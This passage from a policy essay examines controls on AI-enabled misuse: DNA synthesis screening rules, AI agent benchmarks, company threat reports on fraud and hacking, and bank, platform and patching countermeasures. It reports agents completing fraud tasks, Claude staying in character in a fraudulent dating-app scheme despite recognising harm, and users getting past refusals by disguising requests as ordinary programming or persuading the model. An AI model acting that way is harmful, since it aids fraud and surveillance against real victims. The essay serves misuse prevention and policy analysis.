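If a refusal has no consequences, a buyer who keeps trying will eventually succeed. Screening reduces eventual success only if it discourages buyers or leads the police to them. Each increase in coverage also helps more than the one before. When r is 30%, screening the first 20% of orders lowers the chance of success by 7 percentage points, while screening the last 20% lowers it by 39.

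The Sentinel staff found a similar pattern in a more detailed model they built with the biosecurity specialist Rocco Casagrande. In that model, screening achieved very little until 50–60% of suppliers did it, and then quickly became effective. The staff want more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030. This target counts suppliers, not orders, so it could still be far off even if 80% of orders were already screened.

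The calculation assumes that a buyer can't tell which suppliers screen. The Sentinel staff want to preserve that uncertainty because it may deter people from trying. They compare screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars had it.

The comparison with LoJack is only partly convincing. Car thieves usually steal many cars, so even a small risk per theft adds up, and one arrest can prevent dozens of later crimes. Someone planning an attack may need only a few successful orders. Uncertainty probably deters some would-be attackers, but the LoJack results don't show how many.

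### The American policy of November 2026

DNA screening in the United States began as a voluntary industry practice. Companies developed screening software in the mid-2000s, and the government's first guidance, in 2010, was only a recommendation (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). In 2024, the Biden administration made screening a condition of federal research funding, but let suppliers vouch for their own compliance.

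On 5 November 2026, the White House replaced the 2024 framework with the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, or NSTM-6. It arrived 15 months after the deadline that President Trump had set. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains the main rules. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must:

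- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with a tool that NIST has verified
- verify its customers
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years

The policy also requires funded researchers to buy benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, from certified suppliers. A new machine must not run any job that a verified screening tool hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. Building this control into the machine extends it from the sale to every job.

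NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test suppliers with trial orders. Its verified screening tools will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, so reporting won't depend entirely on a supplier's willingness to lose a customer.

A funded researcher who breaks the rules can lose the money immediately and become ineligible for federal funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against the whole institution, which gives universities a strong reason to supervise purchases. The rules take effect in stages and will be in full force in October 2027.

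The policy's biggest weakness is that it applies only to buyers with federal funding, which leaves out private laboratories, companies and individuals. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25% of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding. But the share of research is a poor guide to the share of risk, because someone planning an attack is unlikely to have federal funding.

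The policy will therefore prevent misuse mainly by changing how suppliers screen orders from customers without federal funding. A supplier that has installed a verified tool for its federally funded customers can use it for the others at little extra cost, although NTI points out that nothing requires this. The policy could also influence suppliers abroad, because American buyers account for about 30–40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*). The earlier funding rule had some influence abroad. The Sentinel staff spoke to a German supplier that had adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants.

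Honest buyers need to know which suppliers are certified, but a public list would reduce the uncertainty that the Sentinel staff want to preserve. A law requiring every supplier to screen would largely remove this conflict.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, gives the views of three American researchers. Drew Endy of Stanford considers the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts whether NIST will get enough money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects the policy to make misuse harder and hopes that companies will extend screening to all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that manufacturers don't have to replace machines already in use. She regards screening as necessary but wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in a pandemic whatever its cause.

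### Bills in Congress and plans in Europe

Two bills would extend screening to the rest of the American market. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741) would apply to anyone who sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States, regardless of who funds the research. The Department of Commerce would have a year to write the rules. Suppliers would have to screen sequences, verify customers and face random test orders. They would also take part in a system that compares orders across companies while protecting customers' privacy.

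Customers with a good record, such as accredited universities, could get faster reviews, and suppliers could skip customer checks for clearly harmless products. A company that broke the rules would risk damages of up to $750,000, and an individual up to $500,000. For a large supplier, losing its federally funded customers under NSTM-6 may be a bigger threat than the damages.

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741 on 29 January 2026, and the Senate sent it to its commerce committee. A related House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, 2026). Neither had become law by 12 November, when NTI urged Congress to combine them and pass the combined bill early in its next term. Both bills will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors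 would have to reintroduce them.

The delay matters because NSTM-6 is easier to undo than a law. A future president could revise or withdraw it, as President Trump did with the order behind the 2024 framework.

The European Union's proposed Biotech Act would go further than NSTM-6 by requiring every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU to screen orders. Member states would audit suppliers and could fine them up to 5% of their annual worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the law in 2027. The United Kingdom published voluntary guidance in October 2024, and in 2025 its government named mandatory screening as a priority, according to IFP.

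According to one economic analysis, mandatory screening in the UK would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, with a net benefit of £150 million a year over 20 years. Those figures imply annual costs of about £60 million and benefits of about £210 million. The benefits depend on how likely a deliberate pandemic is and how often screening would prevent one, and nobody can measure either with much confidence. But even a third of the estimated benefits would exceed the costs.

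### Why AI companies want DNA suppliers to screen

On 3 June 2026, leaders of major AI companies, scientists and former officials asked American lawmakers to make screening mandatory. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), in the trade magazine Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News, gives the full text. The signatories included OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the Nobel Prize-winning chemist David Baker. They asked for checks on sequences and customers, and for records that would help investigators trace a threat.

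The AI leaders may support screening because they see controlling supply as the better way to stop a biological attack. The signatories describe the evidence on AI's present effect as mixed, but they expect AI to weaken the barriers of knowledge that have kept people from biological weapons. If that knowledge becomes easier to get, control over materials matters more. Supplier checks also cover people who use an open-weight model or no AI at all.

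A less flattering explanation is that mandatory screening moves responsibility away from the AI companies. Every duty in the letter would fall on DNA suppliers and makers of synthesis machines. The AI companies would pay nothing, and after an attack they could blame the supplier that filled the order. They could also cite strong supplier checks as a reason to relax their models' refusals, which sometimes annoy paying customers.

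A company could sign for either reason, so the signatures alone can't settle the question. Other evidence somewhat favours the first explanation. Scientists and governments recommended DNA screening long before AI companies had anything to gain from it, and many signatories don't work for those companies. Wormuth, who heads the Nuclear Threat Initiative, signed because she considers screening a practical way to reduce a growing risk. Major DNA suppliers, which would bear the costs, also support legislation, partly because it would apply to competitors that don't screen.

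The AI companies have also kept their own controls. OpenAI runs separate biological classifiers on its agents, and Anthropic limits the biological help its public model gives. These expensive safeguards suggest that the companies are not simply trying to hand over responsibility, although fear of lawsuits and bad publicity could be part of the reason for them.

The second explanation still points to a real omission, because the letter wouldn't require AI companies to report users who reveal plans for an attack. These companies' position on a legal duty to report such users would be better evidence of their motives than a letter about others' duties.

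### What AI agents add, and what they can't do in the laboratory

AI agents are already good at some of the computer work related to DNA orders. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on three biology tasks, one of which concerned screening. All the agents beat the median human expert on all three. The experts, biologists with a doctorate or equivalent experience, spent 175 hours on the tasks in total.

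The median expert was a fairly low benchmark in this study. The experts averaged between 20% and 33%, had at most five hours per task, and couldn't use AI. Only 9 to 13 of them attempted each task. The agents were also weakest on the screening task, where they couldn't rely on published methods.

Refusals varied as much as in the phone study. On the screening task, three models refused every time and a fourth refused more than 90% of the time, although the researchers had worded the request to hide its purpose. Several others rarely or never refused. The scores exclude refusals, so they measure what a model can do when it agrees to help, and they are less reliable for the models that usually refused.

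These results make regular updates to screening tools more important. Monrad and colleagues believe many current screening procedures may be inadequate against AI agents unless improved further, and Sentinel is funding work on better ones. NIST's monthly scores should reassure people only if its test sets keep up with what agents can do.

Succeeding in a laboratory is different from performing well at a computer, because people have to handle living material and work out why an experiment has failed. In the largest randomised trial of AI help with laboratory work, which Sentinel co-funded, 153 novices did experiments for eight weeks. Access to mid-2025 AI models didn't substantially improve their performance on the full set of tasks, although the group with AI did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks.

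Laboratory skill was therefore still a serious barrier for beginners, even with AI help. But the models in the trial are now more than a year old, and the Sentinel staff expect a repeat would probably show a larger effect. A small advantage on nearly every task could also become important as models improve, because a long project fails if any essential step fails.

Esvelt estimates that about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills to assemble a virus capable of causing a pandemic, according to AEI. An AI model's refusal would do little to stop these trained biologists, who already have the knowledge, but most of them would still need to get the DNA from a supplier.

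## Fraud, harassment and hacking, which need no restricted goods

People who commit fraud or harassment don't need a licence, a prescription or a supplier who could refuse their order, as a DNA supplier can. A fraudster needs a story and someone to tell it to, and a person who wants to torment a former partner needs only an account. The remaining controls are the model's refusal, the company running the agent, and the services through which the harm reaches the victim.

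| Harm | What the offender needs | Outside services that can step in |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Contact with victims and a way to receive money | Messaging services, app stores and banks |
| Harassment | An account that can reach the victim | Social media and messaging services |
| Fake reviews and mass reporting | Many accounts, or many actions from one account | Review sites and social media services |
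| Hacking | A software flaw or a stolen password | Software makers and the organisation under attack |

Money is the closest thing to a restricted good in this table, because a fraud fails if the payment never arrives. A threat does its harm as soon as the victim reads it.

### Fraud as a series of ordinary steps

Fraud was the easiest kind of misuse for almost every agent that Sun and colleagues tested. The table shows results from their recorded-screen test.

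| Model | Fraud tasks completed | All misuse tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 68% | 48.6% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 60% | 53.5% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 52% | 39.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 34.0% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 46% | 27.1% |

These figures probably understate what the agents can do, because the recorded test is so strict. Small gaps between models mean little. The percentages are consistent with about 50 fraud tasks, but the study's category shares imply that only about 17 of the 144 tasks involved fraud. The study doesn't explain the difference.

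Agents do well at fraud because its steps are ordinary. In one demonstration, even GPT-5.4-medium, the strictest model in the study, posted fraudulent ticket offers under posts about concerts. It then used a target's profile and past posts to tailor a message to that person. This used to take a fraudster several minutes per victim, which limited how many people one fraudster could approach.

After a message is sent, the victim still has to believe it, reply and pay, and the study measured none of this. As an invented example, suppose that 1% of 10,000 recipients reply, that 5% of those pay, and that each loses $2,000. The fraudster collects $10,000 from five people. An agent that doubles the number of messages doubles that total, but a bank that stops half of the payments brings it back to $10,000. A control late in a fraud can therefore make up for a weak one at the start.

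### Harm by repetition

Some actions are harmful only when repeated many times. One bad review is useful to other customers, but a thousand from the same person can ruin a restaurant. Sun and colleagues included tasks of this kind, as well as actions whose harm depends on the setting. For example, commenting that no face is visible in a livestream is innocent if the screen is empty but insulting if a real person is on it.

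A model that judges one request at a time has no good way to deal with repetition. Suppose that one reviewer in 1,000 sells fake reviews and posts 50 a week, while everyone else posts one a week on average. About 5% of all reviews are then fake. If the requests look alike, a model that refused them would block about 20 honest reviews for each fake one. A review site can count the reviews from each account, and if it questioned any account with more than ten in a week, it would catch every seller and bother very few honest people. A seller with many accounts could stay under the threshold, so the site also has to make accounts hard to obtain.

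Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes the largest real example. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Anthropic found that over two weeks in April 2026, Claude ran more than 4,700 invented personalities that chatted with at least 25,000 people. Users paid to keep chatting. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, which would have taken about 160 full-time employees at 20 seconds per message.

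No single conversation revealed the fraud, because the instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app. In a few exchanges, including some in which the user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its written reasoning but stayed in character. Agents in the phone study similarly carried out tasks that they could recognise as harmful.

The studio still needed people for work that Claude couldn't do. About one profile in four belonged to a paid worker, who handled live video calls and social media contacts. Video tools may soon remove the need for people on the calls.

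### What the companies' threat reports describe

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a hacker who used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data and demand ransoms. The hacker hit at least 17 organisations in about a month, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies, and demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in cryptocurrency (The Japan Times, 2025). Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that one person could now do what might once have taken a team of skilled attackers, according to OODA Loop.

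Three months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a group that the company linked to the Chinese state. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations and automated 80–90% of the work. Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025) reports that the group broke into only a few of them.

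The cases from 2026 are more varied. Anthropic's September report describes a lone French-speaking activist who targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations in Europe, and got into at least 14. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that ran romance, investment and gambling scams and impersonated the police. The network may have approached hundreds of people, some of whom apparently lost thousands of dollars. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups, probably in China, that posted political comments under false identities. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported in May that criminals had used AI to find a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool and were planning to exploit it on a mass scale.

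| Campaign | Who noticed | Timing | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion of 17 organisations | Anthropic | About a month of attacks | Account bans |
| Espionage against about 30 organisations | Anthropic | Ten days of investigation after the first warning signs | Account bans and warnings to victims |
| Lone political activist | Anthropic | About a month of activity | Disruption by Anthropic |
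| Dating apps | Anthropic | Two weeks of data, total length not given | Account bans, and details sent to Apple, Google and other AI companies |
| Cambodian scam network | WhatsApp, which alerted OpenAI | Not given | Account bans, and details sent to the authorities |
| Political comments | OpenAI, and apparently X separately | Not given | Account bans by OpenAI and suspensions by X |
| Planned mass hacking | Google | Probably before the attack | Warning to the software's maker |

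In most of these cases, the company acted after the harm had begun, so a ban could only protect later victims. None of the reports includes how long each offender used the service before the company noticed, so outsiders cannot tell whether detection is improving.

A ban usually comes too late to protect an organisation already under attack. In the September report, Anthropic describes several criminals it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. One of their break-ins went from first access to mass theft within hours. Another went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Riley (2026), in *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, reports a similar case from Google that took less than six hours.

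Google's May case is the only one in the table in which a company may have prevented the harm altogether. Google's researchers found the flaw the criminals planned to exploit and told the software's maker. That made the plan useless whichever AI the criminals had used. Google doesn't think they used its own model, Gemini, so its help wasn't a refusal or a ban.

Some offenders also come back after a ban, or never had an account of their own. The political activist worked for a month entirely on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. Suspending a stolen key cuts off an honest customer and does little to identify the thief. In a separate case, the operator of a banned platform regained access within days. Anthropic acknowledges that its ban on a developer in Mali didn't affect the national surveillance system he had built with Claude, because the finished system runs on local models.

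### The cases that nobody caught

All these reports leave out the campaigns the companies missed. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel and "aren't typical misuse". According to *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, or nearly 8,000 a day. Many of those bans may have had little to do with serious harm, since Anthropic also bans people for using Claude from countries it doesn't serve. Even so, we can learn very little from a few dozen case studies about what the other offenders did.

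Outsiders supplied some of the leads. WhatsApp alerted OpenAI to the Cambodian scams, and a group of investigators alerted Anthropic to a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. The AI companies might have found both eventually, but the tips suggest gaps in their own monitoring.

AI companies and platforms could estimate the size of those gaps by comparing their lists. Ecologists use this method to count animals that they can't all catch. If one company finds n₁ campaigns, another finds n₂, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is

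N = (n₁ × n₂) ÷ m

Suppose an AI company finds 40 scam networks, a messaging service finds 50, and ten are on both lists. The estimated total is 200 networks, of which the two companies have found 80. The method assumes each company searches independently, so they would have to compare lists before exchanging tips. It would also undercount networks that are hard for everyone to find. No company has published such a comparison, although the information exchanges these reports describe would make one possible.

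### What refusals did in real campaigns

Refusals removed the worst parts of several operations but did not end them. OpenAI's models refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident, but the same users got other political comments written. Claude refused to name real people as militants for the Russian propaganda operation, which wanted to provoke the security forces into acting against them. The operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. The result was still propaganda, but probably less dangerous to those people.

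Claude also refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building spying software, but the user obtained much of the software through requests that looked like ordinary programming. In another case, a Chinese police academy student persuaded Claude to do work it had at first refused, and received guidance on suppressing ten named citizens. These examples match the phone study's finding that most models refuse overt harm much more often than covert harm. They also suggest that a refusal is more useful if the host treats it as a warning and monitors what the user does next.

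### Controls on accounts and messages

Services that carry messages can make each account more expensive. Researchers at the University of Cambridge, who tracked the trade in phone-verified fake accounts, reported in 2025 that prices ranged from about ten cents to nearly five dollars, depending on the country. A thousand accounts would therefore cost roughly $100 to $5,000. The higher figure would deter someone who posts insults for fun, but not a profitable fraud ring. Stricter identity checks would raise the price further, but they would also exclude people without documents and expose dissidents who need to stay anonymous.

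Rate limits have had a measured effect on at least one service. In April 2020, WhatsApp stopped people from forwarding a message to more than one chat at a time if others had already forwarded it many times. The company reported that the number of such forwards then fell by 70%. This is good evidence that a limit can reduce volume, and the limit applies equally to a person and an agent. It is weaker evidence that a limit reduces harm, because WhatsApp counted all such forwards, including harmless ones such as jokes and prayers.

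Websites often detect bots by the technical traces an automated browser leaves. Sun and colleagues point out that an agent operating a phone through its ordinary touch controls doesn't leave those traces. It can also use functions that some services offer only in their phone apps, such as private messages. The phone study didn't test how often the apps would have caught an agent anyway.

Even perfect detection of agents would become less useful over time. Millions of honest people now have an agent that can send messages for them, so a message sent by software is no longer strong evidence of abuse. Services can rely more on an account's conduct, such as how many strangers it contacts and how many of them complain, since these signs apply whether a person or an agent sent the messages.

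The difficulty of attracting readers also limits some campaigns, however much text an agent produces. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, and hardly anyone responded to them. Most posts from the two groups in OpenAI's June report also had little or no visible engagement. According to Anthropic, propaganda carried on state radio and television had the widest real audience. Private fraud and harassment are less subject to this limit, because people usually read messages sent to them individually.

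### Stopping the money

Banks can still freeze a payment after the model, the host and the messaging service have all failed to stop a fraud. In 2024, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center tried to freeze payments worth about $848 million in 3,020 fraud cases, and it secured $562 million, or 66%. That is a high rate for money that had already left the victim's account, but it covers only the cases in which the centre attempted a freeze. People reported losses of $16.6 billion to the centre that year, so the frozen money was about 3% of the total.

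A fraudster can move stolen money on within hours. Since October 2024, British banks have been allowed to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. British payment firms must also reimburse most victims tricked into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving firms split the cost. In the reimbursement scheme's first year, victims recovered more than four-fifths of the money lost in eligible cases.

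Reimbursement by itself moves the loss from the victim to the bank, and the fraudster still gets paid. Its value as a control is that a bank liable for half of the loss has good reason to question a new account that suddenly receives money from strangers. Honest customers occasionally face delays as a result, which can be serious for someone about to complete a house purchase.

An agent doesn't help a fraudster much when a bank holds a payment. It can write a more convincing story, and may coach the victim on how to answer the bank's questions, but it can't release the payment. Cryptocurrency weakens this control because no bank can reverse the transfer. The extortionist who used Claude Code demanded payment in cryptocurrency.

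### Fixing the software, and finding the people

Software updates are an outside control on hacking, and almost as general as a restriction on goods. Once a software maker fixes a flaw and customers install the fix, no attacker can exploit that flaw, with or without AI. Anthropic found that the attacks in its September report mostly relied on familiar weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and equipment that nobody had updated. But some of the attackers used flaws that the software makers didn't know about, so customers had no fix to install.

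AI makes slow updates more dangerous. Suppose every two weeks, half of the users who still lack a fix install it. If criminals need 30 days to learn how to exploit the flaw, about 23% of users are still exposed when the attacks begin. If AI cuts the time to three days, 86% are exposed. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, reports that more autonomous attacks are already leaving defenders less time to respond. Automatic updates would help most because they don't depend on a busy administrator.

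Stolen passwords need a different remedy, such as login checks that ask the owner to confirm on their own phone. In tests Google published in 2019, these checks stopped all of the automated attacks, 99% of the mass phishing attacks and 90% of the targeted ones. Criminals have improved since then, but the results show how effective a simple check can be when it relies on a device the attacker doesn't have.

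Police action can reduce attacks too, though the effect may fade. Collier, Thomas, Clayton and Hutchings (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, studied its effect on services that overload websites for a fee. Taking down a single service reduced attacks only briefly. An FBI operation in December 2018 that combined several takedowns with arrests cut them by about a third for at least ten weeks. A broad operation removes many of the services that customers of a closed one could switch to.

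Arrests are difficult when the offenders live abroad, and the people typing the messages may not be the ones who profit. Debts, fines and escape attempts appear in the Cambodian network's records, and OpenAI found signs that some of the network's workers were victims of trafficking. Banning the workers' accounts may protect the people they contact, but only local authorities can free the workers or arrest their bosses.

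### Whether refusals matter more without a restriction on goods

Refusals matter more in one respect when no seller is involved. A licence check can still stop an order for a dangerous chemical after an agent agrees to place it, but if the agent agrees to send a thousand threats, only the service that delivers them can block them. Refusals also deprive the user of the agent's labour, which matters more for fraud, harassment and hacking than for other harms.

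But offenders can switch to other agents. In the phone study, the three small open-weight models that run on a home computer never refused, and GUI-Owl was the best of all the agents at fraud. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that offenders may use different AI models at different stages of an operation, as the dating-app studio did. OpenAI has also reported that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises locally run Chinese open-weight models.

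In hacking, by contrast, the best hosted models evidently offer something for difficult work that offenders can't easily replace. Most attackers can't build their own models and rely on established services such as Gemini, according to Security Affairs' *Google*, an article about a Google report from February 2026. Criminals steal and resell access to hosted models, which they would have little reason to do if free models worked as well. One group in Anthropic's September report tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased version of Claude and failed every time.

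The value of a refusal depends on how demanding the task is. For a single insult it is close to zero, because the user can type the insult in a minute. For routine fraud it depends on how many offenders switch to a local model. Suppose that half of them switch and maintain their full volume, while the rest work by hand at a tenth of theirs. Perfect refusals at every hosted service would then reduce losses by 45%. If 90% switched, the reduction would be only 9%. A bank control that stopped 45% of fraudulent payments would be equally effective in both cases, provided that the fraudsters found no other way to get paid. If half of the offenders switched, refusals and the bank control together would cut losses by about 70%, so weakness in one is a poor reason to neglect the other.

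Strict limits on the most capable hosted models probably prevent more harm from hacking than from fraud, at least until open-weight models catch up some months later. That delay is most valuable if AI developers give software makers early access to a strong model, so that they can find and fix flaws before criminals can get an equally strong model that nobody monitors.
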